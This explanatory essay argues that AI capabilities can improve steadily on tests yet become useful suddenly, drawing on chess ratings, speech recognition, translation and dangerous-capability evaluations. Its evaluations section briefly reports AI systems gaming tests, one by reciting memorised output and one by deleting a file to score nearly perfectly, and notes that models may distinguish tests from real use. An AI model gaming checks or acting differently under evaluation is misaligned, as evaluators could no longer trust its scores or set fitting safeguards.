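# Usability thresholds and why dangerous AI capabilities can look negligible until they are not

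## Test scores and practical usefulness

Before an AI company releases a new model, it usually tests whether the model could help someone do serious harm, for example by breaking into computer systems or making a biological weapon. A low score can be falsely reassuring, because an AI system can improve steadily on a test for years while nobody has a practical reason to use it, and then become worth using within a short time. The usability threshold is the level of performance at which the system becomes worth using. This matters for safety because developers and governments choose safeguards partly based on test results, and safeguards take time to build.

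### Computer chess

Computer chess has an unusually long record of steady improvement. From 1984 to 2023, the Swedish Chess Computer Association played chess programs against one another and published a rating for each. It used the Elo system, in which a player gains points for each win and more for beating a stronger opponent. The top rating rose from 1631 at the end of 1984 to 3573 at the end of 2020, an average of 54 points a year. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump in these ratings between 1984 and 2018 as large as ten years of ordinary progress. The one notable jump, in 2008, equaled about four years of progress, and part of it came from faster computers that the association introduced for its tests.

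A popular account of what this meant for human players comes from a post by Andy Jones, who works at the AI company Anthropic. Jones compares chess to the replacement of horses by engines. Steam engines improved steadily for two centuries after 1700, yet 90% of the horses in the United States disappeared between 1930 and 1950. Chess programs, Jones writes, gained 50 Elo points a year for 40 years. In 2000 a grandmaster could expect to win 90% of games against a computer, and ten years later the same grandmaster would lose 90%. Jones argues that progress was steady but equivalence came suddenly. The post then describes how language models took over, within months, most of the questions that new colleagues used to bring to Jones.

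The Elo formula allows a check on the chess figures. If a player leads an opponent by d rating points, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. Equal players expect 50%, a lead of 100 points gives 64% and a lead of 200 gives 76%. For an expected score of 90%, 10^(−d/400) has to equal 1/9, so d is 400 × log10(9), or about 382 points. A player who expects only 10% trails by the same 382. To take a grandmaster from one to the other, a program therefore has to gain about 763 points, and at 50 points a year that takes some 15 years, not ten.

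Jones's starting date is also wrong. The leading program at the end of 2000 had a rating of 2607, and a human would have needed a rating of about 2989 to expect to score 90% against it. The highest human rating on record, Magnus Carlsen's 2882, is about 100 points lower. In July 2000 the program Deep Junior scored 4½ points out of 9 against a field of grandmasters in Dortmund, so the best programs and strong grandmasters were already about level.

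The formula gives a better chronology when applied to the Swedish ratings and a grandmaster with a constant rating of 2600.

| End of year | Top program's rating | Grandmaster's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 1827 | 99% |
| 1990 | 2138 | 93% |
| 1993 | 2235 | 89% |
| 1995 | 2306 | 84% |
| 2000 | 2607 | 49% |
| 2005 | 2808 | 23% |
| 2007 | 2935 | 13% |
| 2008 | 3238 | 2% |
| 2020 | 3573 | under 1% |

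The fall from roughly 90% to below 10% took 15 years, from 1993 to 2008. These percentages are approximate because Elo ratings are strictly valid only among the players whose games produced them, and the association tied its list to human ratings through a limited set of games against people. Actual matches followed the same trend. At the 1989 Harvard Cup, four human players scored 13½ of 16 points against four programs. Six players scored 23½ of 36 in 1995, and three grandmasters scored 3½ of 12 in Bilbao in 2004.

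So Jones is wrong about the dates but right about the overall pattern. Between 1985 and 1990 the top program gained 311 points, and its expected score against the 2600-rated grandmaster rose from 1% to 7%. Between 1995 and 2000 it gained 301 points, and its expected score rose from 16% to 51%. A year's progress of 50 points adds about seven percentage points to the expected score when the two sides are level, but only about a third of a percentage point when the program's expected score is 1%. Specialised machines outside the Swedish list were stronger, and Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen in a tournament in 1988. But a 2600-rated grandmaster who played only the list's leading programs would have noticed little change during the 1980s, because the formula still gives the top program an expected score of less than 4% at the end of 1989.

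How sudden this looks depends on the choice of opponent. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that programs took about 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman play, from a rating of around 800 in 1957 to 2902 in 2006, when Garry Kasparov held the highest human rating at 2851. The early figures rest on weak sources, according to the page. Against any single player, the change took about a third of that time, or roughly 15 years, which is still long. Chess shows that results can stay near zero through years of real improvement and then move quickly, even if the improvement itself doesn't speed up. Chess alone gives no reason to expect a change within months.

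### Skill, score and usefulness

The chess record mixes quantities that are easy to confuse. One is underlying skill, the gradually changing ability that a test score is meant to reflect. Nobody can observe skill directly, so Elo treated it as the average around which a player's individual performances vary and estimated it from wins, draws and losses.

A test score depends on the test as much as on the skill. By the Elo formula, the top chess program of 1985 would have scored about 1% against a grandmaster rated 2600 and 87% against a club player rated 1500.

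Usefulness is what a person with a goal gains by using the system, compared with what they could do without it. The club player of 1985 could have learned a good deal from the program's moves, but a grandmaster preparing for a title match would have learned very little and lost time checking its suggestions. Even a carefully measured score cannot show how useful a system is, because usefulness depends on the user.

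Whether progress looks steady depends on the scale used to measure it. Elo is a logarithmic scale, on which every 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. A steady gain of 50 points a year increases the odds by a third every year, so the same progress is a straight line on a chart of ratings and an exponential curve on a chart of odds. Chess at least has one accepted scale. Language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT, do not, and the same models can appear to improve in a straight line on one respectable measure of general ability and along a steep upward curve on another.

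The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, uses the term "evaluation gap" for the fact that a model's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict its practical value or its risk. The report finds that test results often overstate practical value because the tests leave out much of the complexity of real work. For dangerous capabilities, this would be an error on the safe side only if the gap stayed the same from one model to the next.

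### Benchmarks and how they award points

Most published test scores for AI models come from benchmarks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) defines a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. In GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the model's final answer exactly matches the correct one. A benchmark has construct validity if its score is evidence about the phenomenon. Problems from a mathematics exam that forbids calculators, for instance, use numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, and success on them does not predict success on problems with larger numbers.

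Bean and colleagues worked with 29 expert reviewers to examine 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only about half of the benchmark articles offered any evidence of construct validity, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A typical benchmark score therefore measures skill on tasks that only resemble real work, often without a margin of error.

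Benchmarks also differ in how they score partly correct answers. Pass/fail scoring gives a point only for complete success and produces a full success rate, the share of attempts in which the model completes the whole task. Graded scoring gives points for completed steps, milestones or items on a marking scheme, and produces a partial-credit score. Suppose a model attempts twenty tasks of ten steps each and always gets nine steps right. Its partial-credit score is 90% and its full success rate is zero. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 81% of benchmarks used exact matching for at least part of the score, while 21% used a metric that allows partial credit.

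Which method is better depends on the threat. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, a guide by practitioners at the testing firm Pattern Labs, point out that pass/fail scoring gives no credit to a model that carries out 90% of a process correctly and fails at the last step. They think the full success rate is suitable when the concern is a model acting on its own, because it has to complete the whole process to do damage. If the concern is a model that assists a human attacker, scores on the separate steps are more informative, because the human may be able to complete the step the model fails.

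### Dangerous-capability evaluations

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could cause severe harm or help someone cause it. Some are ordinary benchmarks, such as multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge. Others are practical exercises, often "capture the flag" challenges from hacking competitions, in which the model has to find text hidden in a deliberately vulnerable system. The most expensive kind, an uplift trial, gives one group of people the model and another group only the usual tools, then compares what they achieve. The difference between the groups is the model's uplift. Of the three kinds, uplift trials come closest to measuring usefulness directly.

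Gekker and colleagues argue that the design of a test should start from the decision it will inform. Whoever commissions the test first identifies that decision, then who might cause harm and in what circumstances, then which capabilities those people lack, and only then how much of such a capability is too much. In their running example, an official must decide whether to allow the release of a model and fears that software developers at power plants or similar sites could use it to attack their own employers. The test should cover only what the model would add, so it should leave out general programming skill, which these developers already have, and the ability to scout the target from outside.

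Developers run such evaluations on their own models, as do government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and independent evaluators such as METR and Pattern Labs. Most of the testing happens shortly before release, though developers also test during training and after later upgrades. The results inform decisions about whether to release the model, who may have access to it, and which safeguards must be in place first. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, twelve companies published or updated documents in 2025 describing how they plan to manage such risks. Many of these plans include a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the company promises stronger protection.

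If a test misses a real capability, developers may release a dangerous model with weak safeguards. An overly strict test may lead them to hold back a useful model needlessly, and people may then distrust the next alarm. Developers have already had to act without a clear answer. In 2025, several released new models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons, although no test had shown that the models would do so.

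Test scores can overstate or understate a model's ability. Gekker and colleagues describe a model that solved a hacking challenge by reciting the expected output of a command it had never run, evidently because the challenge was in its training data. Another system had to make its output match the contents of a file; it deleted the file, returned nothing, and earned a nearly perfect score. Scores that understate ability are more worrying for safety. Testers often cut the model off from the internet, which a real attacker would have. They may also put too little effort into elicitation, the work of bringing out a model's full ability through prompts, tools or further training. Models also increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability could go undetected.

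Even when testers avoid all of these errors, a score close to zero may reveal almost nothing about how far behind a model is. In June 1985 Kasparov, then the challenger for the world chess title, played 32 chess computers at once in Hamburg and won every game. Twelve years later IBM's specialised machine Deep Blue beat him in a match. The Hamburg result was accurate, since Kasparov was rated 2715 and the best commercial programs around 1800, which by the formula gives a machine less than a 1% chance in each game. But if all 32 machines had been rated 2200, each would have had only about a 5% chance, and Kasparov would still have won every game roughly one time in five (leaving draws aside). No program on the Swedish list reached 2200 until 1993. The Hamburg result could therefore hardly distinguish the machines of 1985 from machines eight years more advanced. The rating list could, because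 it was based on games between opponents of similar strength.

A tester who records no successes on a dangerous task today is like a spectator in Hamburg, but has no rating list and no formula for converting skill into results. What, if anything, can that tester conclude about the next model?

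## What a usability threshold is

To judge how far a model is from being useful, a tester needs a measurable definition of "useful". Speech recognition is a good field for working one out, because since about 2000 researchers have repeatedly measured how accurate a transcript has to be before people do better with it than without it.

### The break-even inequality

A system is worth using, for a particular person and task, when the value of its output, minus the cost of running, checking and repairing it, exceeds the best alternative:

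V − C_run − C_check − C_repair > A

The usability threshold is the level of performance at which the two sides are equal.

V is the value of the finished result after the user has corrected the mistakes they noticed. Mistakes they missed reduce V and sometimes harm someone else. Kadoma, Shrivastava and Naaman (2026), in *Lost in Transcription*, found that errors in machine-made subtitles lower people's ratings of both the speaker and the content.

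C_run covers money, waiting and preparation. C_check covers finding out whether the output is right, which the user has to do even when the output is perfect, because they don't know that in advance. C_repair covers fixing mistakes, and it can be higher than the number of mistakes suggests. *Speech error correction* (Larson and Mowatt, 2003) reports that 32% of corrections to dictated text fix problems that an earlier correction created. At that rate, 100 recognition errors lead to about 147 corrections.

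A is the net benefit the person would get from the best alternative, such as doing the work by hand, hiring someone or going without. People dictate at about 102 words a minute, but time spent on corrections could cut this to less than ten. That is no better than typing on a phone's screen and far worse than typing on a full keyboard, where people manage 50 to 100 words a minute. The same dictation software could therefore be almost worth using on a phone but far from worth using at a desk.

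Most of the research measures accuracy by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. *Effects of Speech Recognition Accuracy on the Performance of DARPA Communicator* (Sanders and Le, 2004) gives the example of a user who says "I want to recognize speech" to a system that hears "I want to wreck a nice beach". The system gets two words wrong and adds two more, so with five words spoken, the word error rate is 4/5, or 80%.

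The Icelandic parliament provides a worked example of the inequality. It used to pay a transcription service to type up each speech, and its own editors then prepared the text for publication. Fong, Borsky and colleagues (2018), in *Manual Post-editing of Automatically Transcribed Speeches from the Icelandic Parliament*, gave the editors machine transcripts of 239 speeches instead and recorded how long they took. Both routes end in the same kind of published text, so V is the same on both sides and only time matters. The best-fitting straight line was

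editing time per word = 1.08 + 0.019 × e seconds

where e is the percentage of words that differ between the machine transcript and the published text. The 1.08 seconds are mostly the cost of reading, and the rest is the cost of repair. Editors working from human transcripts the following week needed 1.32 seconds per word. Setting the two equal gives e = (1.32 − 1.08) / 0.019, or 12.6%. The machine transcripts differed from the published text by 24% on average, and editing them took 1.52 seconds per word, so the editors were worse off by 200 seconds for every thousand words.

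The 12.6% figure is less exact than it looks. The correlation between errors and editing time was only 0.33, so errors account for about a tenth of the variation in editing time. Fong and colleagues also fitted a line to editing time as a multiple of the speech's length, and by that measure the break-even point is about 3%.

Whether a system is above the threshold also depends on whose time and expenses are counted. A machine transcript took the editors about 36 extra seconds per minute of speech, but it saved the parliament a typist, who can need more than five minutes to transcribe that minute. The system could therefore be well above the threshold for the parliament even if it was below the threshold for the editors.

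### Experiments with transcripts and captions

Gaur, Lasecki and colleagues (2016) searched most directly for a break-even point in *The Effects of Automatic Speech Recognition Quality on Human Transcription Latency*. They recruited online workers to transcribe one-minute clips from TED talks. In the larger of their two studies (first reported in Gaur, 2015), one group of 16 people typed from scratch, while nine other groups of 16 corrected machine transcripts, each group at a different word error rate from 15% to 55%. To make the mistakes realistic, the researchers changed a setting of the speech recogniser instead of inserting errors by hand. Correcting was faster than typing only when the word error rate was below about 30%. The second study, in which 16 people each worked at several error rates, pointed to the same figure.

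Correction is slow because the worker has to listen, read, compare and fix, while a typist only listens and types. Mistakes that sound like the right word are especially easy to miss.

Munteanu, Penn and colleagues (2006), in *Measuring the acceptable word error rate of machine-generated webcast transcripts*, studied people who want information from a recording rather than a clean text. They asked 48 people to answer questions about recorded lectures. Each person worked with a perfect transcript, with transcripts at 25% and 45% word error, and with no transcript. The researchers found that transcripts with 45% error were unsatisfactory and concluded that 25% or less would be acceptable. They tested nothing in between, so the break-even point could lie anywhere in that range. Speech recognisers of the time typically had word error rates of 45% to 50% in real lecture halls.

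Users of live captions have no time to go back and work out a mistake. Pan, Jiang and colleagues at IBM (2009) showed short English videos to Chinese university students and then asked them comprehension questions (*Effects of Automated Transcription Quality on Non-native Speakers’ Comprehension*). In each of the two main experiments, 24 participants watched two clips without captions, two with perfect captions and two with machine captions.

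With 10% word error, the machine captions clearly improved comprehension. With 20%, the improvement was marginal, and a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 8% of the time if the captions had no effect. In a pilot with 35% error, participants understood less than they did without captions, and half of them said the captions were distracting enough to get in the way. Pan and colleagues call 20% the critical level, but their evidence for this is one borderline result and a pilot with six people, which is much weaker than the evidence for a benefit at 10%.

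Pan and colleagues also looked for a "good-enough" level, beyond which reducing errors further would no longer help, but did not find one. Perfect captions were significantly better than captions with 10% error, so a system can pass its usability threshold and still have plenty of room to improve.

*The Effects of Errors in Speech Transcription* (Bao, Ahmed and Stuerzlinger, 2022) is weak evidence against a threshold near 30%. The researchers had people enter phrases by voice and secretly added plausible errors at a rate of 33%. They found no significant effect on performance or on the participants' experience. However, participants' comments suggested that the choice of phrases may explain the lack of effect, which shows how much the result can depend on the material.

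### Steady improvement and a sudden change of choice

Munteanu and colleagues found that people's performance fell linearly as the transcript's word error rate rose, with no sudden drop. But a person can only open the transcript or not, and the better choice changes at a single error rate.

The Icelandic equation shows how both can be true. The table applies it to a 1,000-word speech for two editors, one who has to use the machine transcript and one who can choose a human transcript instead.

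| Words that differ from the published text | Editor who must use the machine transcript | Editor who is free to choose |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | loses 520 seconds | no change |
| 30% | loses 330 seconds | no change |
| 20% | loses 140 seconds | no change |
| 12.6% | breaks even | no change |
| 10% | saves 50 seconds | saves 50 seconds |
| 0% | saves 240 seconds | saves 240 seconds |

An editor who must use the machine saves 19 seconds for each percentage point the error rate falls, whether the rate is near 40% or near 10%. An editor who is free to work without it gains nothing as the rate falls from 40% to 12.6%, then saves 19 seconds for each further point. So even when the technology improves at a constant rate, it becomes no more useful to someone with an alternative until it reaches the threshold. In an uplift trial, a model below the threshold would produce no gain, or a loss if participants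 felt obliged to use it.

The table also shows that the gain just past the threshold is small, because the benefit starts from zero when the choice flips. A system becomes very valuable only with further progress, or when the choice flips for many people and tasks at about the same time.

In *ASR Satisficing*, Stark, Whittaker and Hirschberg observed people switch from mostly using transcripts to mostly abandoning them as the error rate rose. Eight people used transcripts of news broadcasts either to summarise a story or to pick out the most relevant one, and they could give up on the text and listen instead. They gave up in 2 of 16 cases with perfect transcripts, 3 of 16 with 16% error, 13 of 16 with 31% error and 10 of 16 with 50% error. Between the two better kinds of transcript and the two worse kinds, abandonment rose from 5 of 32 cases to 23 of 32, while the average time needed rose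 only 16%, from 335 seconds to 390. Eight people are too few to locate the threshold precisely or to read anything into the drop from 13 to 10.

### Tasks with different thresholds

There is no general level of accuracy at which speech recognition becomes useful. Sanders and Le studied 533 calls from 2000 and about 1,200 from 2001 to experimental telephone systems for booking travel, which eight research groups had built for the US defence research agency DARPA. Success declined roughly in a straight line as word error rose, though Sanders and Le had expected it to "fall off a cliff" above some error rate. Most callers completed their booking when word error was 50% or less. A booking system needs only a few facts, such as a city and a date, and it can ask again if it misses one.

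Errors also reduced callers' success less in 2001 than in 2000. Sanders and Le credit better dialogue strategies, which helped the systems finish the task even after misrecognizing what the caller said. A usability threshold can thus fall while accuracy stays the same, because errors have become easier to repair.

Searching an archive also tolerates many errors. Allan reports in *Perspectives on Information Retrieval and Speech* that a search engine for spoken documents loses less than 10% of its effectiveness even with error rates of around 40%. Allan's explanation is that important words usually occur several times in a recording, along with related words, so the search can miss a few and still find the right document.

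The threshold is stricter in classrooms. Pan and colleagues review interviews with 44 students with disabilities at eight universities and colleges who had used machine transcripts of their classes. Most students liked the transcripts when the error rate was below 15%, and they gave negative feedback when it was above 30%. The interviewers did not measure how much the students learned, so these are thresholds for satisfaction. A student who cannot hear the lecture has little chance of noticing or correcting a wrong word in the transcript.

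The threshold for a single task depends on how familiar the user is with the material. *Automated speech tools for helping communities process restricted-access corpora* (2022) describes work on old recordings of an endangered language in which some of the speech is English. Machine assistance cut the time needed to find and transcribe the relevant passages of a half-hour recording from 2.95 hours to 2.36. The transcribers coped well even with a system that got 36% of the English words wrong, probably because they had already spent nearly 40 hours correcting transcripts of the same speaker.

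Word error rate is an imperfect measure of what users need. In focus groups for *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025), deaf and hard-of-hearing readers cared just as much about qualities that the common measures ignore. *Measuring the Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition Solutions* (2024) compares commercial services and finds that live transcription is significantly less accurate, and that error rates vary so widely that an average can mislead. A service whose average comfortably meets a student's threshold may still be unusable for that student in a particular lecture.

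### Experts, novices and users who misjudge

Suppose an expert needs 60 minutes to write a document and 20 to check and repair a machine's draft. A novice needs 120 minutes to write the same document but 150 to check the draft, because they have to look everything up. Using the draft saves the expert 40 minutes but takes the novice 30 minutes longer than writing the document themselves. If the novice skips the check, the mistakes stay in and V falls instead. The system has passed the usability threshold for the expert but not for the novice, so it has no single threshold.

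Imperfect tools can also help novices more than experts, because novices usually do worse without them. *Is Semi-Automatic Transcription Useful in Corpus Creation?* (Simonotti, Pannitto and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which four experienced and seven inexperienced transcribers worked on Italian conversations, first by hand and then by correcting the output of Whisper, a speech recogniser from OpenAI. Five of the seven novices made fewer errors with Whisper, compared with only two of the four experts. One novice's word error rate fell from 39% to 29%, and another's from 33% to 22%. The comparison is rough, since almost everyone worked on a different type of conversation in the two sessions, but the results don't support the idea that imperfect tools mainly help experts. Skill lowers the threshold by making the output easier to check, but also raises it by improving the work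 people can do without the tool.

The evidence that the machine saved time in this experiment is less clear than Simonotti and colleagues suggest. They found a significant increase in speed using a statistical model, but in the raw figures for two-hour sessions, the 11 transcribers completed 3,255 seconds of audio by hand and 2,684 with assistance, and only four of them completed more with assistance. Part of the assisted session was spent preparing Whisper's output, and this recurring time should be counted in the inequality.

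Even so, nine of the 11 considered the assisted method at least slightly more practical. They may have misjudged it, but if correcting is less tiring than typing, they were right, and a measure based only on minutes overstates the burden of using the machine.

The workers in the experiments by Gaur and colleagues misjudged when to give up on the machine's text. Correcting it was slower than typing from scratch above 30% error, but workers began to abandon it in large numbers only at around 45%. Above 50% error, 42.5% of them cleared much of the text and started again, compared with 7.1% below 30%. Total time peaked at about 45% error and then fell because people threw away the worst transcripts. In the study where each person saw several error levels, those who had worked with good transcripts became less willing to abandon poor ones.

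People also seem to err in the other direction, since Stark and colleagues' participants twice gave up on a perfect transcript. They are not very sensitive to differences in quality either. In both of Pan and colleagues' experiments, exactly two thirds of the participants agreed that they had noticed errors in the captions, although one group saw twice as many errors as the other.

The definition therefore has to refer to what users actually gain, whatever they believe about it. The point at which people start or stop using a system is also worth knowing, but it is a separate quantity, and in Gaur and colleagues' data it differed from the usability threshold by about 15 percentage points. Finding the threshold requires comparing users' results with and without the tool, rather than asking them whether it helps.

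### Human parity, trend breaks and adoption

Human-level performance is a poor guide to when machine transcription becomes useful. A machine transcript can be worth correcting at an error rate of just under 30%, which is three to ten times the 3% to 10% that Simonotti and colleagues cite for human transcribers. In Iceland, the editors' alternative was a finished human transcript, so the machine had to come much closer to human quality before it saved them any time. Even a perfect machine transcript would have reduced editing time by only 4% relative to the length of the speech, or by 18% per word.

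Parity is also hard to establish, because two transcripts with the same number of errors can take very different amounts of work to correct. Mansfield, Ng and colleagues (2021) point out in *Revisiting Parity of Human vs. Machine Conversational Speech Transcription* that most comparisons rely on word error rate alone. They look for finer differences in conversations where machines had already matched humans on that measure.

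A usability threshold is also different from a break in a technical trend, the kind of jump that AI Impacts looked for in the chess ratings. If word error falls by two points a year from 40%, it reaches the 30% threshold after five years with no change in the trend. A fall from 60% to 45% in a single year would be a large break in the trend but of no use to the typists in Gaur and colleagues' experiments. A forecaster who watches only for jumps in the technology will miss the first case and may raise a false alarm in the second.

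Widespread adoption can come well before or long after the threshold. The Icelandic parliament was already bringing its transcription system into regular work, although it slowed the editors down. The editors rated only 11% of the machine transcripts as bad and were satisfied with the system overall. Adoption perhaps lags more often, because people have not heard of a tool, cannot get permission to use it or do not want to change their habits. Low use is therefore weak evidence that a system is useless, and it is even weaker evidence for a dangerous capability, since one capable user may be enough to do harm.

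After the first users break even, use could spread faster if users' thresholds are close together. If everyone's threshold lies between 28% and 32% word error and the error rate falls by two percentage points a year, the system becomes useful to everyone within two years. If thresholds range from 3% to 50%, as they roughly do across the tasks in these experiments, the same rate of progress takes more than 23 years to reach everyone.

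## How sudden the change was in translation, image recognition and coding

When a field has both test scores and a separate record of what people gained, researchers can check how quickly the technology became useful and why. Users can see a sudden change because the technology improved steadily until it passed their usability threshold, or because progress suddenly outpaced its earlier trend. They can also see one when a company replaces an old product with a new one, giving them the results of several years of research in a single day.

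### Google's switch to neural translation

Researchers usually score machine translation with BLEU, which measures how far the output overlaps with a translation by a person. A program takes every run of one, two, three and four words in the machine's output and works out what share of each kind also occurs in the human reference. If those shares are p1 to p4, then

BLEU = 100 × B × (p1 × p2 × p3 × p4)^(1/4)

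where B is 1, or less if the output is shorter than the reference. BLEU is cheap to compute, but it ignores meaning. For the Spanish search "ropa femenina", one system gave eBay "women's clothing" and another gave "clothes female". The two have no word in common, so if the first were the reference, the second would get no credit at all, although most shoppers would understand it.

BLEU scores did jump at Google. Google Translate started in 2006 with a phrase-based system, which cuts a sentence into fragments, looks them up in a statistical table and joins the results. *The Great A.I. Awakening* (Lewis-Kraus, 2016) describes a test in early 2016 of a neural network that took in whole sentences. It beat the old system by seven BLEU points in English-to-French translation. Macduff Hughes, the director of Google Translate, told the researchers that the old system had not improved even half as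 much in four years, so the gain equalled more than eight years of progress at that rate. Human raters, who scored sample sentences from 0 to 6, gave the neural system about 0.4 points more, roughly as much as the old system had gained since its launch.

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports ratings for six language directions, each based on 500 sentences from Wikipedia and news sites.

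| Direction | Old system | Neural system | Human translators | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 4.89 | 5.43 | 5.50 | 87% |
| French to English | 5.05 | 5.34 | 5.40 | 83% |
| English to French | 4.93 | 5.30 | 5.50 | 64% |
| Spanish to English | 4.87 | 5.19 | 5.37 | 63% |
| Chinese to English | 3.69 | 4.26 | 4.64 | 60% |
| English to Chinese | 4.04 | 4.59 | 4.99 | 58% |

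Wu and colleagues describe this as a reduction in translation errors of roughly 60%, but the figure refers to the gap between the machine's average score and the human average. Raters gave each sentence an overall score rather than counting its errors. On their scale, a 4 means that a sentence keeps most of the meaning but may contain grammar mistakes. Only Chinese to English moved from below 4 to above it. French to English was already a full point above 4 before the switch.

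The research behind the new system had advanced in smaller steps. Le and Schuster (2016) recall in *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale*, the post that announced Google's launch, that neural translation at first only matched phrase-based systems on modest-sized public datasets. On a standard public English–French test, a phrase-based system scored 37.0 and earlier single neural systems scored between 31.5 and 39.2. Google's single model reached 39.9, and a combination of eight models reached 41.2, a few points above the phrase-based system.

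BLEU also rose at least once without a benefit people could detect. A final round of training raised the BLEU score of Google's combined system from 40.35 to 41.16, while its human rating went from 4.46 to 4.44.

In February 2016 the neural system was still too slow to launch, taking ten seconds to translate a ten-word sentence. The Translate team added artificial delays for a small share of users, who did not notice when a translation took five times as long as usual but did notice when it took eight times as long. In the break-even inequality, better quality had raised V, but the waiting time in C_run was still far too high. Google cut the waiting time with special-purpose chips. It launched Chinese to English in September, at about 18 million translations a day, and added seven more languages in November. The improvement became the top trend on Twitter in Japan overnight.

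This was a real technical break for Google's own system, and a product release delivered it to users all at once. But the old system was already useful. Google Translate had more than 500 million monthly users around the time of the switch and had long been one of the company's most popular services. For most of those users, the old system had already passed the usability threshold, at least for the short fragments of text that many of them wanted to translate.

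### Translators and shoppers

Professional translators have a stricter threshold, because their alternative is to translate the text themselves. Sanchez-Torron and Koehn (2016), in *Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editor Productivity*, measured how much BLEU matters to them. The researchers trained nine phrase-based English-to-Spanish systems, halving the training text each time, from 14.7 million sentence pairs for the best system to 57,000 for the worst. Nine translators then corrected the output to human quality.

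Each additional BLEU point saved 0.16 seconds per word, or about 3–4% of the editing time. Average editing time fell from 5.03 seconds per word with the worst system (24.9 points) to 4.06 with the best (30.4 points), with no sign of a sudden drop. If the same slope held for the seven points that Google gained, a translator would save about 1.1 seconds per word, or roughly a quarter of the editing time. Translators differed from one another by more than that, with the fastest needing 2.9 seconds per word and the slowest 6.4. Nobody translated from scratch in this experiment, so it cannot locate the threshold at which editing machine output becomes faster than translating unaided.

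Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues (2021) added that comparison in *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance*. Fifteen professionals translated from English to Czech using output from 13 neural systems, a finished human translation, or only the source text. The steady relationship disappeared. Across all the systems, each additional BLEU point was associated with 0.04 seconds more per word. Among the best eight, it was associated with 0.51 seconds less, but Zouhar and colleagues warn against reading that as a real saving.

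Translating from scratch took 6.0 seconds per word. Editing machine output was faster for seven of the 13 systems, but BLEU scores were little help in predicting which seven. Output from the system with the lowest score, 25.4, took 5.1 seconds per word to edit, while output from one that scored 37.4 took 6.5. Output from another system with almost the same high score took 8.0 seconds, but reviewers found the least serious errors in the texts edited from it, so part of the extra time may have improved the quality.

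These timings are noisy. Translators took breaks mid-document, and the researchers had to cap thinking time at ten seconds per word. Each system's output also went to different editors for different documents, so differences in timing between systems partly reflect how fast the editors worked. Still, by 2021 a user could not have used BLEU scores to identify a usability threshold, even for one language pair and one kind of work.

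The best evidence on economic value comes from eBay, which in 2014 replaced Microsoft's Bing Translator with its own system for shoppers in Spanish-speaking Latin America. The new system began translating their searches into English in May and item titles into Spanish in July. *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?* (Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu, 2018) compared US exports to these countries through eBay with exports to countries where the translation had not changed. It estimated that the new system increased exports by 17.5%, or by up to 20.9% with other time windows. The version published in *Management Science* (Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu, 2019) lowered the estimate to 10.9%, which is the better figure to use.

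eBay had measured the change in quality in several ways. Three language experts judged translations of the 500 most common searches, and the share that a majority accepted rose from 84.4% to 91.4%. For item titles, according to MIT News' *When machine learning packs an economic punch*, acceptance rose from 82% to 90%. BLEU went from 41.01 to 45.24, as ChannelX's *eBay artificial intelligence tool sees cross-border sales boosts* (2019) reports. An improvement that looks modest as a rise of seven or eight percentage points therefore removed nearly half of the unacceptable translations.

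The effect was larger for items with long titles, for cheaper items and for less experienced buyers. That fits the explanation that bad translations made products hard to find and judge. A single shopper may well have had a sharp threshold, since someone who cannot find an item does not buy it. But across many shoppers and products, a moderate improvement in translation led to a similarly moderate increase in trade that already existed. The timing was abrupt only because eBay changed the software on a particular date.

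It also helped that nobody had to learn anything. Shoppers typed the same searches and got better results. Brynjolfsson told MIT News that most uses of machine learning need other changes first and take longer to produce benefits.

### Image recognition

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and from 2010 researchers competed each year to build programs that could classify them. A program could name five categories per image and made an error if none was right. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) puts the best error rate in 2010 at 28.2%. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet reached 16.4%, or 15.3% in a variant with extra training images, and in 2015 another network reached 4.5%. Five untrained people who tried the task for AI Impacts had a median error rate of 19%. The better of two annotators who had practised the categories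 had an error rate of 5.1%.

So programs took about three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one, compared with decades in chess. Exactly when they passed the trained level is uncertain, because the 5.1% figure comes from one person and 1,500 images, and with a sample of that size the true figure could be from about 4% to 6%.

AlexNet is the most famous example of a break in AI progress. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* finds that it was not a jump of more than ten years. AlexNet was three years ahead of trend when measured by the error rate, four by its logarithm and six by its inverse. AI Impacts prefers the last two measures because going from 2% error to 1% is harder than going from 50% to 49%.

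The trend rests on only two contests. The winners' error rates were 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, and another fall of 2.4 points would have given 23.4% in 2012. AlexNet beat that by 7 points, or 2.9 years of progress. The same calculation would give 1.5 years if the 2011 winner had done one point better, and 6.4 years if it had done one point worse. AI Impacts' result therefore rules out very little beyond the claim that the contest data show a jump as large as AlexNet's fame would suggest. AlexNet was clearly a large improvement for one year, but the baseline is too short to tell how unusual it was.

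ImageNet is also a poor measure of practical usefulness, since hardly anyone needs to sort photographs into a thousand categories. Face recognition is closer to a practical task. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests commercial software by giving it a picture of a person and having it search a large database of portraits for another picture of them. The best software failed in 5% of these searches in 2010, 4% in 2014 and 0.2% in 2018. NIST attributed the improvement after 2014 to convolutional neural networks, the same kind of network as AlexNet.

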